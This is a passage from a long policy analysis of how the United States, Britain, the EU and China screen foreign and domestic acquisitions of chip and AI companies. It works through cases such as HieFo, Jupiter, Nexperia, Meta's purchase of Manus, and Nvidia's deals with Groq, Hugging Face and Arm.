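| Equipment, leases and contracts | Sale within 180 days to a buyer CFIUS accepts | Customers who leave in the meantime |
| Patents and technical files | Transfer or destruction of all copies, which auditors may check | Copies that outsiders already hold |
| Stocks of chips | Sale with the rest of the business | Chips that HieFo has already shipped |
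| Access to know-how | No access for outsiders until the sale is complete | What people remember or have already passed on |

CFIUS may inspect HieFo's premises in the United States, copy its records and interview its staff. HieFo must also report its progress every week. These broad powers work best on things an inspector can find. If someone sent a design file to a third party in May 2024, an audit in 2026 might reveal the transfer but would not recover the file.

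The engineers are a harder problem, because a new owner needs them to run the factory and they are free to refuse. HieFo announced at the time of the sale that it had engaged nearly all the key scientists, engineers and operating staff of the old business. Many of them presumably knew the technology before HieFo existed, so the purchase changed who directed their work more than what they knew. If they disperse, the United States could recover the machines but lose the ability to use them well.

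For these reasons the order addresses the supply risk better than the risk to secrets. A new owner can sell future chips to American customers, but it can't undo what a Chinese owner may have learned in the first year. Even the benefit to supply depends on finding a buyer who wants a business that EMCORE had closed. The order exempts the Americans on HieFo's board from some of its restrictions, which may allow them to take part in a solution. The deadline was 1 July 2026 unless CFIUS extended it.

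The low price is a poor measure of what was at stake. In June 2026 the Commerce Department signed a letter of intent to give another company, Coherent, up to $50 million to expand its indium phosphide factory in Texas, according to Compound Semiconductor's *$50m Chips Act funding for Coherent InP fab expansion*. Coherent's project is much larger than EMCORE's old business, so the two sums aren't directly comparable. Still, the government was offering about 17 times the EMCORE price to expand the American indium phosphide production it was trying to protect.

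### When the owner does not sell

A presidential order to sell depends on the owner's cooperation, which the government did not get in the case of Jupiter Systems. Jupiter, a Californian company with about 30 employees, makes processors for the large video walls in military and other control rooms. Suirui, a Chinese video-conferencing company, bought it in February 2020 for $7.5 million, according to The Wire China's *Behind the Screens* (2026), and did not notify CFIUS.

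CFIUS contacted the companies in March 2024 and received the information it wanted that October. Jupiter's products were already in US military systems and critical infrastructure, and CFIUS was concerned that someone could tamper with them to access data or disable equipment. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Sues To Enforce President Trump's Order* (2026) reports that the companies rejected the conditions CFIUS proposed and refused to discuss giving up the deal voluntarily. In July 2025 the President gave Suirui 120 days to sell Jupiter. CFIUS extended the deadline twice, finally to 3 February 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's complaint.

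The government sued six days after that deadline passed, the first time it had gone to federal court to enforce a presidential order of this kind. On 26 May the court put Jupiter into receivership, giving an outside manager control of the company while the case continued. The judge found that only removing Suirui's control would address the risk in the meantime (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Suirui and Jupiter appealed (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Suirui And Jupiter Systems Appeal Injunction, Receiver Order*).

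Suirui may have had less freedom to sell than most reluctant sellers. Its chief executive told US officials that he reported to the Chinese authorities after each meeting and had to satisfy both governments. A US order can require a Chinese parent to sell, but it can't make Beijing approve the sale. With a receiver in place, the court no longer had to rely on Suirui to run the American company while the sale was pending.

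More than six years passed between Suirui's purchase of Jupiter and the receivership, including 26 months after CFIUS first made contact. Under Suirui's ownership, Jupiter hired more staff and bought more parts in China, according to court documents that The Wire China examined. Selling the company would end any future interference by Suirui, but the government would still have to check the equipment already installed. CFIUS could have dealt with all of this far more easily in 2020, before the deal closed.

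### What sellers lose

The visible costs of screening look small. Companies abandoned seven deals in 2025 over CFIUS's concerns or conditions, about 2.6% of the estimated total for that year. But this figure leaves out the bids that foreign companies never made because they expected trouble, and the cost of delay to deals that eventually go through.

A failed sale can be expensive for the owner. In 2016 Philips was to receive $2.9 billion for 80.1% of Lumileds. After that deal collapsed, Philips sold the same stake to Apollo, an American investment firm, at what Tom's Hardware calls a steep discount. CFIUS can't be blamed for the whole drop in price, because the first bidder may have valued Lumileds more highly than anyone else did, or offered too much. Sanan's 2025 offer of $239 million for the whole company is an even worse guide to the cost of the failed sale, because Lumileds had been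 through bankruptcy by then.

Qualcomm's shareholders may also have lost out, because those who wanted to sell to Broadcom could not. When Broadcom (2018) accepted the President's order, it thanked Qualcomm's shareholders for their "significant support". However, Broadcom had an interest in making that support sound large, and the shareholder vote that would have measured it never took place.

Screening can lower a company's sale price even if CFIUS never blocks a bid for it. Suppose a chip start-up is worth $100 million to a foreign bidder, $90 million to one American bidder and $70 million to another. In an open auction, the foreign bidder wins at a little over $90 million, because its closest rival drops out at that point. If the foreign bidder stays away for fear of a long review, the first American bidder wins at a little over $70 million.

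The founders and their investors are then about $20 million worse off. The American buyer is about $20 million better off, since it pays $70 million for something worth $90 million to it, so the country as a whole loses little at first. If two foreign bidders had stayed away, the country could have lost as well. The longer-term effect on founders matters more. People who expect to sell for less may start fewer companies, and investors may put less money into them, which would work against the policy's aim of protecting American technology.

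To measure this effect, a researcher needs an estimate of how many bids there would have been without the screening. A common method is to compare industries that a new law affects with industries it doesn't, before and after it takes effect. Say that foreign companies buy 30 of every 1,000 firms a year in the affected industries before the law and 18 afterwards, a fall of 12. In the other industries the number falls from 25 to 20. If the affected industries would otherwise have followed the same path, the law accounts for seven of the 12 lost takeovers and general conditions for the other five. (These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.)

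That assumption is hard to defend for the main American reforms. Congress tightened the review in 2007, just before a financial crisis that cut takeovers of all kinds and hit some industries much harder than others. It tightened it again in 2018, during a trade dispute with China, so a fall in Chinese bids for technology companies could have several causes. Studies of start-ups also have no data on companies that were never founded.

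Even a good estimate of lost takeovers would not show how much screening costs the country. Some of the missing buyers would have invested more in research than the existing owners did, and others would have cut it, as the Treasury feared Broadcom would do at Qualcomm. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to track research spending, patents and staff for years after both completed and failed deals. Those two groups also differ from the start, because CFIUS chooses which deals to resist.

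### The leak that did not happen

The benefits are even harder to measure than the costs. When a President blocks a sale and the technology doesn't appear in China, the block may have worked, or the buyer may never have intended to send it there. If the technology does appear, a Chinese company may have developed it independently, hired the right engineers or stolen the files. Officials may know more from intelligence, but they keep most of it secret, and they have an interest in believing that their interventions were necessary.

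The law does not require this kind of proof, since the President may act on what a buyer "might" do. That is reasonable for a preventive power, but it leaves very little to check the decision against later.

Whether blocking a deal is worth the cost depends heavily on judgement. If a block costs the people involved $50 million and a leak would do $5 billion of damage, the block must lower the chance of a leak by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile ($50 million ÷ $5 billion). For a deal like Broadcom's, where the damage would have been a slow loss of influence over technical standards, the harm is hard to estimate even roughly, and the change in its probability is harder still. And if the same secrets could leave with an engineer or through a hacked server, blocking the sale may lower the total risk by less than officials suppose.

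## How do Britain, the European Union and China review such deals?

Britain's filing requirement, unlike the American one, applies wherever the buyer comes from, and depends on what the target company does and how many shares the buyer gets. In the European Union, each country decides for itself, under common minimum rules that take full effect in January 2028. China's review covers foreign investment in China, but in April 2026 officials used it to undo an American company's purchase of a company in Singapore.

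| | Britain | European Union (revised regulation) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must file | Parties to share purchases above certain thresholds in listed sectors | Foreign investors in listed sectors, with the national authority | The foreign investor or the Chinese party, for defence-related investments of any size and for control in other important sectors |
| AI | A listed sector; ready-made business tools will drop out | General-purpose AI relevant to space or defence | No separate entry; lawyers read "key technologies" as including AI |
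| Chips | Part of "advanced materials", moving to a sector of their own | Research, development and production | No separate entry |
| Does the buyer's nationality matter? | Not for the duty to file | Yes, and an EU subsidiary of a foreign owner counts | Yes; investors from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan also count |
| IP licences | Reviewable, with no duty to file | Common rules cover investments; countries may go further | Not named; technology-export rules may apply |
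| Time | About 95% of filings cleared within 30 working days | National deadlines, partly harmonised | 15, 30 and 60 working days, extendable |
| Remedies | Prohibition; a deal that skipped compulsory approval is void | For each country to decide | Conditions, prohibition or unwinding, with no appeal |

### Britain and the Manchester licence

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, which came into force in January 2022, made filing compulsory for certain share purchases in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. Such a deal is void if completed without approval, and the parties may face civil and criminal penalties, according to Mondaq's *UK National Security and Investment Act Reforms*. This is harsher than the American approach. The buyer in a void deal never legally acquires the shares, whereas HieFo owned EMCORE's chip business for 20 months before the US President ordered it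 to sell.

The filing test applies regardless of the buyer's nationality. According to Dechert, it has even covered some reorganisations within a single corporate group, which the government now intends to exempt. A British fund that planned to buy a British chip designer with borrowed money could therefore have to file. It is unclear whether British ministers would treat a shrinking research budget as a threat to national security, as the US Treasury did in Broadcom's case.

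Parties need not notify the government when they buy assets or license technology, but they may do so, and the government can call in such deals for review. The first deal it blocked under the Act was an agreement by the University of Manchester to license technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. The technology, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, is for sensors that process images on the same chip that captures them. The licence would have let the Chinese company develop, manufacture and sell products based on it, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022).

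The Secretary of State blocked the licence on 20 July 2022, reasoning that the technology had both civilian and military uses and could help someone build defence capabilities (Linklaters, *First deal blocked under UK's NSIA*).

The university is thought to have notified the government voluntarily, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *First Prohibition Order under U.K. NSI Act 2021*. A less cautious licensor could have signed the licence and sent the designs without telling anyone. Officials could still have called the licence in once they heard of it, but perhaps too late. Britain has broad legal power over licences, but its use in practice depends on someone telling officials in time.

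In March 2026, after a 12-week consultation, the government announced changes to the sectors. Semiconductors, critical minerals and water will each get their own sector, bringing the total to 20, according to Hill Dickinson's *Upcoming changes to the National Security and Investment Act*. Many respondents had complained that the definition of AI was too broad. The new one leaves out off-the-shelf systems that companies use for standard business tasks, but presumably still covers frontier developers.

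The government also rejected a parliamentary committee's proposal to fast-track investors from allied countries, similar to the scheme the US Treasury is testing with its Known Investor Program. Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors* notes that the government replied that it already clears about 95% of notifications within 30 working days.

### The European Union's common minimum

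In the EU, only national governments can block a foreign investment, and there is no EU equivalent of CFIUS. The EU's first screening regulation, adopted in 2019 and in force since 2020, set up a system for national governments to share information about foreign investments with each other and with the European Commission, which can give its opinion on a deal. The regulation did not require any country to screen investments.

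The Council adopted the EU's revised regulation on screening foreign direct investment on 8 June 2026, and the EU's Official Journal published it on 26 June, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026). It entered into force 20 days later, but member states have until 17 January 2028 to bring their laws into line. Until then, mainly the national law of the country concerned applies to an investor in a European AI company.

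The EU's new requirement that member states screen foreign investment will change little by itself. According to JD Supra's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*, 26 of the 27 already had screening laws in force, and Cyprus was expected to follow in April 2026. The common list of sectors matters more. Every member state will have to require prior authorisation for foreign investment in companies that research, develop or produce semiconductor technology, according to Noerr's *European Parliament votes on new FDI Screening Regulation*. This would cover even a chip designer with ten engineers and no factory.

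The AI category is narrower. JD Supra describes it as focusing on general-purpose AI with relevance to space or defence. Armed forces can use the same general-purpose models as everyone else, so a developer's argument that its model is an office assistant with no military purpose would look weak. But 27 governments will apply the test, and some may accept that argument.

The revised rules also reach foreign investors who buy through a subsidiary in the EU. Every country must be able to call in deals that nobody notified, for at least 15 months after completion and in some cases up to five years, according to Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland*. (The American power to do this never expires.)

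The European Commission has proposed an Industrial Accelerator Act that would add a parallel EU-level review of certain high-value investments, according to Weil's *Tighter Borders, Higher Stakes*.

### Nexperia, a company in two halves

Screening applies to purchases, so it is of little use against an owner who bought a company long ago. The Dutch government faced this problem with Nexperia, a Nijmegen company that makes basic chips for cars and appliances. Nexperia does not make AI accelerators, but its case shows what can happen when a government takes charge of a chip company that already has a foreign owner.

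Wingtech, a Chinese technology company, bought Nexperia in 2018. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department added Wingtech to its entity list, which restricts exports to listed companies. American officials later warned the Dutch that more measures were likely unless Nexperia replaced its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, according to Jacobs in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff*.

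On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law for securing essential supplies. This gave the economic affairs minister the final say over company decisions. In October the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which deals with disputes over how companies are run, suspended Zhang. It also put the votes attached to Wingtech's shares under independent administration, so Wingtech could no longer direct the company even though it still owned it.

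China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Honda halted production of some cars, and Nissan cut output at two factories. Beijing lifted the ban after Presidents Trump and Xi met in late October, and in November the Dutch government gave up its powers over the company as a "show of goodwill", according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Nexperia did not go back to its Chinese owner, contrary to some headlines, because the court's measures stayed in force.

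The Dutch government intervened to protect the supply of chips, and a shortage followed within weeks. The shortage doesn't prove the intervention was a mistake, since nobody knows what Zhang would have done if he had stayed. In February 2026 the court found signs that he had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation and restricted the powers of European managers, and it ordered a full investigation. But the order gave the minister authority over a head office in Nijmegen, while customers depended on a factory in China.

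Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries stopped following instructions from head office in October 2025, and the company says it has no control over them today. The Chinese side says head office interrupted deliveries of wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made. The Chinese arm has been testing domestic suppliers as a replacement source, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*.

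Wingtech is suing Nexperia and three of its executives in China for 8 billion yuan, about $1.19 billion. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029, so the parties can't settle the dispute by dividing up the Chinese business before then unless the court suspends the freeze. Wingtech has suffered too. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 90% lower than a year earlier, and its auditor could not verify 57% of its assets.

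On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber imposed further interim measures, including an order that Wingtech withdraw certain claims in the Chinese litigation. Penalties for disobeying are capped at €300 million. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. If the claims it must withdraw include the 8 billion yuan lawsuit, the maximum penalty is less than a third of what Wingtech hopes to win, so the company might choose to disobey and pay the penalty.

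### What China can review

China's security review resembles the American one in several ways. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's economic planning agency, runs it jointly with the Ministry of Commerce. The NDRC's *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020) require a filing before any foreign investment in defence-related businesses. In other important sectors, such as information technology and "key technologies", the parties must file if the investor gains "actual control".

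Under China's rules, an investor has actual control if it holds at least half of a company's equity, or if the votes from a smaller holding give it major influence over the company's decisions. Major influence over staff, finances or technology also counts, however the investor obtained it. This test is narrower than the American rule for sensitive businesses. A foreign fund that bought 4% of a Chinese AI developer and sent a silent observer to board meetings would probably not have to file, but CFIUS could review the equivalent American deal.

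Officials have 15 working days to decide whether a deal needs a review, 30 for an ordinary review and another 60 for a special one. The total is 105 working days, or 21 weeks without holidays. Time the parties spend gathering further documents doesn't count, and the review period restarts if they change their proposal. Parties who refuse to file must sell what they bought and restore the earlier situation. Anyone, including a rival company, can suggest that the office look at a deal.

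Two other Chinese regimes can affect a sale. Technology-export rules require permission to send listed technologies abroad, but the list does not cover AI in general. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* points out that the list's entry for speech technology and AI interfaces covers only technology designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. The competition authority can review mergers, including small ones that the parties didn't have to report, if it has evidence of harm to competition.

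Neither export controls nor merger review suits a government that wants to reverse a completed deal quickly. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) explains that export rules do not let officials undo a change of ownership. Merger review is slow, and the authority would have to publish its reasons. A security review requires no published reasons, and under China's Foreign Investment Law the parties cannot challenge its outcome in court.

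### Meta buys Manus, and gives it back

Manus is an AI agent that plans and carries out tasks such as market research with little supervision. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in April 2022, reportedly built the early version. A Singaporean company with almost the same name was founded around 2023. In spring 2025, Manus's developers raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American investment firm, and by that summer they were moving their headquarters and core team to Singapore.

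On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies did not disclose the price, which press reports put at between $2 billion and $3 billion. In January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce said it would assess whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports, data transfers and outbound investment.

The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that in March the authorities restricted two of the founders from leaving China. But according to Chambers, the Wall Street Journal described the restriction as guidance rather than a formal ban, and the Ministry of Commerce said it was unaware of the matter.

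China's security review office prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus project" on 27 April 2026 and ordered the parties to withdraw from the deal. Its decision was one sentence long and gave no reasons. According to O'Melveny, this was the first time China had used these rules to unwind a completed deal.

Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one, but Chambers suggests why China counted the deal as foreign investment in China. The rules cover investment conducted in China "directly or indirectly", and the order referred to a project rather than a company. Officials seem to have treated the research in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as a single process involving the same technology and team. On that view, the sale gave a foreign buyer control of something that began in China.

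This reading explains the order's wording, but a founder still cannot tell how much connection to China is too much. It is unclear from the decision whether five years of work abroad would be enough, or whether the result would change if only one of the founders had ever worked in Beijing, and a court will not settle these questions.

The motive is also uncertain. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), writing from a Beijing law firm, suggests that officials worried about losing AI technology, data and skilled people, and saw the relocation as an attempt to evade review. The Decoder reports that a person briefed on the decision gave the Financial Times a different emphasis. Because a finished deal is hard to unwind, this person said, the order was largely a warning to others and a source of leverage before a meeting between Xi and Trump.

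The parties did unwind the deal, though. Early investors including HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) had reported by 12 August that Tencent and other original shareholders were buying it from Meta. On 1 September Manus announced that it was formally independent again under its founding team, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*.

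Returning the shares took about four months from the order, but other effects of the deal were harder to reverse. Some users had to back up their data and restore it afterwards, and the service was interrupted. Meta had already built the technology into some of its products, and its engineers had months to learn how Manus worked. China recovered the company and the team, but it can't have recovered what those engineers had learned, just as the United States couldn't recover the knowledge in the HieFo case.

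A new Chinese regulation might let officials step in earlier next time. Since 1 July 2026, it has let the government review outbound investments and transfers of related assets for their effect on national security. The rules, translated in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, treat sending engineers abroad, training people overseas and giving technical help remotely as possible transfers of controlled technology. Under them, officials could perhaps have questioned Manus's move to Singapore before any American buyer appeared.

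### One firm, several governments

A deal that needs approval from several governments fails if any one of them refuses, so in practice the most hostile government decides the outcome. If three governments each clear 90% of deals of a certain kind, and decide independently, 73% of those deals get all three approvals (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With five governments, 59% do. Real decisions are not independent, because officials talk to one another and have similar concerns, so the share of deals that fail is probably smaller than this calculation suggests.

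Regulators can block a deal to protect competition as well as national security. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, on competition grounds, even though US authorities had been ready to clear most of it. Regulators in several countries also reviewed Nvidia's failed bid for Arm.

Contradictory orders from two countries are worse for a company than a refusal, which only ends the deal. A Dutch court has told Wingtech to drop claims it is pursuing before a Chinese court, and Suirui faced a similar conflict between Washington and Beijing over Jupiter. The United States left more room for compromise over TikTok. Under the settlement of January 2026, American investors took a majority of a new joint venture that runs the US business, and the Chinese parent, ByteDance, kept 19.9%.

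When governments disagree, each tends to prevail over the assets and people within its borders. In the Nexperia dispute, the Dutch kept the head office and China kept the factory. Meta and Manus's company were both outside China, but two of the founders were reportedly in the country, which may help explain why the parties complied with an order that Beijing could hardly have enforced in California.

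A chip designer without factories could split in a similar way, with each country keeping the engineers who live there. A frontier developer might split differently, because both sides could keep a complete copy of the model weights. They would then dispute control of the people and computing power needed to train the next model.

The threat of Chinese retaliation makes it riskier for governments to block or remove Chinese investors. China's new regulation on outbound investment allows the government to restrict trade with, and investment by, foreign organisations that unreasonably deprive Chinese investors of their rights. A European minister deciding whether to remove a Chinese owner must now consider what China might withhold in return, as the Dutch discovered when China withheld car chips. The threat should work best against countries that depend on Chinese factories and have little to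 threaten China with.

These controls may affect founders long before they try to sell. Around the time of the Manus decision, Chinese agencies told prominent AI companies, including Moonshot AI and Stepfun, to refuse American investment unless they had advance clearance, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026). American rules have restricted some investments in Chinese chips and AI since January 2025. A start-up with Chinese roots and American backers might therefore need permission from both governments to raise money, and it would have fewer bidders if its owners wanted to sell.

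## Which deals escape foreign-investment review?

CFIUS can review a deal only if it involves a foreign investor. Many of the largest AI deals of 2025 and 2026 had American buyers, so CFIUS could not review them, no matter how much they changed who controls chips, models and related software. Foreign investors can also avoid review by taking few enough rights in a company, and some technology changes hands without anyone buying a company.

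### American companies that buy each other

When one large American company buys another, the federal review is about competition. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the parties must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, and they generally have to wait 30 days before closing. Either agency can ask for more information and go to court if it thinks the deal may substantially lessen competition. Who might get hold of the target's secrets, or whether the new owner will keep its laboratory open, matters only so far as it affects competition. (Britain's compulsory security filing, by contrast, applies to domestic buyers too.)

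On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and download AI models, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia says more than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models. Up to $1 billion of the price is for retaining employees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

Many developers choose their AI models on Hugging Face. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raises the possibility that Nvidia will steer them toward its own products. The Justice Department has been looking into whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of one of the main channels through which AI models reach developers, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised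 in a blog post that the platform will stay open and that developers won't have to use Nvidia's technology. That promise may not bind a successor, and Huang was out of the job from 12 November to 1 December.

As of 4 December 2026, the deal had not closed. It still needed regulatory clearance, and the companies were aiming to close in the first half of 2027.

Security officials would probably have other questions, such as who at Nvidia could see which companies download which models, and how the platform checks uploads for malicious code. Nvidia has no general duty to answer them before closing the deal. Competition officials sometimes look at related issues. In December 2025 Nvidia bought SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers relevant to national security. Some AI specialists worried about losing access to the software, and the Justice Department has examined the purchase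 as part of its wider antitrust investigation of Nvidia, which began under President Biden.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor went through much faster. Cursor, made by Anysphere, is a code editor with AI agents that write and review software. SpaceX signed the merger agreement in June 2026 and closed the deal on 14 August, paying in shares at an implied value of $60 billion, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*. The deal needed regulatory approval, which came on schedule, The Next Web reports in *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal, and Cursor was buying*.

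There was a respectable argument for allowing the deal. IPWatchdog's *Re-Spacing Cursor in the AI Stack* (2026) predicted in May that a merger would probably increase competition, even though it would combine a supplier with a customer, along with some overlapping products. SpaceX's AI division had been struggling to win business customers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Cursor had many customers but too little computing power.

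Even if that is right, the merger also gave SpaceX a tool that works inside other companies' source code. SpaceX told investors that developers' daily use of Cursor could supply data for improving its models. A security reviewer might have asked for limits on what SpaceX could collect from, say, a defence contractor that uses Cursor, but a competition official who expects the deal to help competition has little reason to.

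Much of the technology had moved before the merger closed in August, so blocking the deal then would have been too late to prevent that transfer. Under a partnership that began in April, SpaceX supplied computing power and Cursor contributed staff, datasets, documentation, prompts and code. The two companies released a joint model, Grok 4.5, in July.

Merger review in the United States has also become lighter for now. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports a significantly smaller filing burden and the departure of the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in February 2026, after less than a year. In June the FTC ended its review early for Elon Musk's purchase of Mesh Optical Technologies, which designs optical links for AI data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Secures FTC Clearance to Acquire SpaceX Alumni Startup Mesh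 Optical* (2026). Colorado and Washington now require their own filings for certain deals, but like federal merger review, these concern competition.

### Nvidia and Groq

Groq designs chips for inference, which means running trained models. On 24 December 2025 it announced an agreement with Nvidia under which it stayed in business but lost much of its leadership. The price is uncertain. Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put it at $20 billion in a letter to Nvidia, while *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports*, a Reuters report published by CNA, puts it at $17 billion.

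| | What Nvidia got | What stayed with Groq |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | A non-exclusive licence to the inference chip designs | Ownership of the designs, and the right to license them to others |
| People | The chief executive, the chief operating officer and many other key employees | The rest of the staff |
| The business | No purchase of the company itself | The company and its cloud computing service |

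Under American merger rules, an exclusive licence can count as the purchase of an asset, which the parties must report if it is large enough. A non-exclusive licence generally doesn't count, because the owner can still license the same thing to somebody else. Hiring people doesn't count either. Nvidia could therefore argue that it didn't have to report its non-exclusive licence or its hires, although together they may have given it most of what it would have wanted from a takeover.

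The price suggests that Groq's engineers were a large part of the bargain. The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq* puts Groq's last valuation at about $7 billion. On either figure for the price, Nvidia paid more than twice that for a licence that its rivals could in principle buy too. Groq's right to license its designs to a competitor is also worth less if the people who could adapt those designs now work for Nvidia.

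Groq is still an operating business that sells cloud computing. In August 2026, it announced it was raising $350 million in a round that Nvidia planned to join.

Warren and Blumenthal wrote that the deal appeared to be structured to evade antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia replied to such criticism by calling Groq "a prime example of the American system working as designed". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January that his agency had begun looking at deals of this type. The Justice Department opened an investigation soon after the announcement and later sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. People familiar with the inquiry told reporters in September that it could end in a fine but probably wouldn't undo the deal.

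The maximum fine for failing to file is a little over $53,000 a day, or about $19 million for a whole year. That is roughly 0.1% of the $17 billion price, too little to make a company give up the deal. The department's other line of inquiry could matter more. According to NDTV, officials have explored whether Nvidia offered customers larger allocations of its scarce AI chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors.

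Foreign companies could copy this structure. An early draft of the 2018 CFIUS reform would have covered American companies that supplied critical technology, together with technical support, to foreign partners under almost any arrangement. Businesses objected, and Congress left most such transfers to export controls. If a foreign company licensed an American chip design and hired the designers, the main question would therefore be whether the technology needed an export licence, and a design on no control list often would not need one.

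### State funds that buy shares without votes

Gulf state funds have bought shares in American frontier developers on terms that seem close to the passive stakes that CFIUS can't review.

In March 2024, an investment company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, agreed to pay about $500 million for shares in Anthropic that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling. It was the largest buyer. CNBC reported at the time that the shares carried no votes and that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national-security grounds. No law required Anthropic to exclude them, so a private company decided which foreign governments could become its shareholders.

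The second case is MGX, another Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, which joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024. Press reports described no board seat for MGX. According to those reports, investors in the round could ask for their money back if OpenAI failed to change its corporate structure within two years. Such a right gives investors no vote and no access to model weights. But it can put pressure on a company that has already spent the money, and it concerned one of OpenAI's most important decisions.

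Financial information does not count as technical information under the CFIUS rules, so a fund can receive revenue figures and still count as a passive investor. Its remaining influence comes mostly from the prospect of investing in the next funding round, because a developer that needs tens of billions of dollars every year or so has good reason to keep its richest investors happy, whatever rights their shares carry. It would be very difficult to write a rule against this kind of influence, and there is little public evidence that either fund has used its position to obtain technology.

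### Rented chips, published weights and departing engineers

Some deals provide access without anyone buying a company or shares. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX close to $45 billion for computing power, about $15 billion a year, and Google has a similar arrangement. SpaceX is trying to catch up with both companies in AI. Neither customer gave up any shares, so there was no merger to review, but if SpaceX withdrew the capacity, Anthropic would have to find an enormous number of chips elsewhere.

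Such arrangements are common. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) recounts that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Any one of them may be harmless, but a review that examines deals one at a time will have trouble assessing their combined effect.

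Publishing a model's weights makes them available to anyone, so there is no buyer to investigate and no later order can recall the copies. American export rules generally don't apply to technology that its owner has already published. Publication has benefits, since outsiders can study and adapt the models. Officials who wanted to restrict it would need a rule about publication itself, because reviewing who owns the publisher would be an indirect way to do so.

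Engineers can resign, and California, where many of these companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. However, export rules limit what departing engineers may pass on, and can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even inside the United States.

The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has legislated on one further route, American investment in Chinese companies, in Public Law 119-60, the defence authorisation act of December 2025. The act covers investment in companies that have ties to China or several other adversaries and work on semiconductors, AI, supercomputing, quantum technology or hypersonic weapons. The Treasury can prohibit some of these investments and require investors to report others. It has 450 days from enactment, until March 2027, to write the detailed rules.

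The law restricts investment because American investors often bring advice, contacts and credibility, which may help a Chinese chip designer more than the cash does. But it applies only to investors, so it would not stop a Chinese company from hiring an engineer who has left Nvidia or downloading a model that an American company has published.

### How competition officials stopped Nvidia from buying Arm

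In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, the British designer of processor instruction sets, from the Japanese group SoftBank for $40 billion. CFIUS had no obvious role because the buyer was American. Yet the deal would have given the leading designer of AI chips control over designs that most of its rivals depended on.

The British government, the European Commission and the FTC examined Nvidia's bid to buy Arm from SoftBank, and Nvidia and the FTC discussed possible remedies, as Next INpact's *Rachat d'ARM par NVIDIA* reported. In December 2021 the FTC sued to block the deal. Arm licensed its designs to nearly everybody and competed with almost none of its customers, so they trusted it with their confidential plans. The FTC argued that Nvidia could use Arm to see those plans, withhold designs from rivals, and drop research that would help them. Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal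 in February 2022.

These fears overlap heavily with those CFIUS had about Broadcom and HieFo. British ministers had ordered a national security inquiry alongside the competition one, but the parties abandoned the deal before the security inquiry produced a final decision.

The FTC could use competition law against Nvidia's purchase of Arm because Nvidia competed with Arm's customers. It would have had a very weak case against an American investment firm with no chip business, because that firm would have had no rivals to harm. Yet if the firm had planned to borrow $30 billion and repay it out of Arm's research budget, its purchase might have damaged chip design more than Nvidia's would have.

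The Arm case has led to little since. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain, the EU, France, South Korea and China have opened inquiries into Nvidia's business practices, but Kirkwood judged at the end of 2025 that the inquiries had largely stalled.

### Should officials review domestic deals for security?

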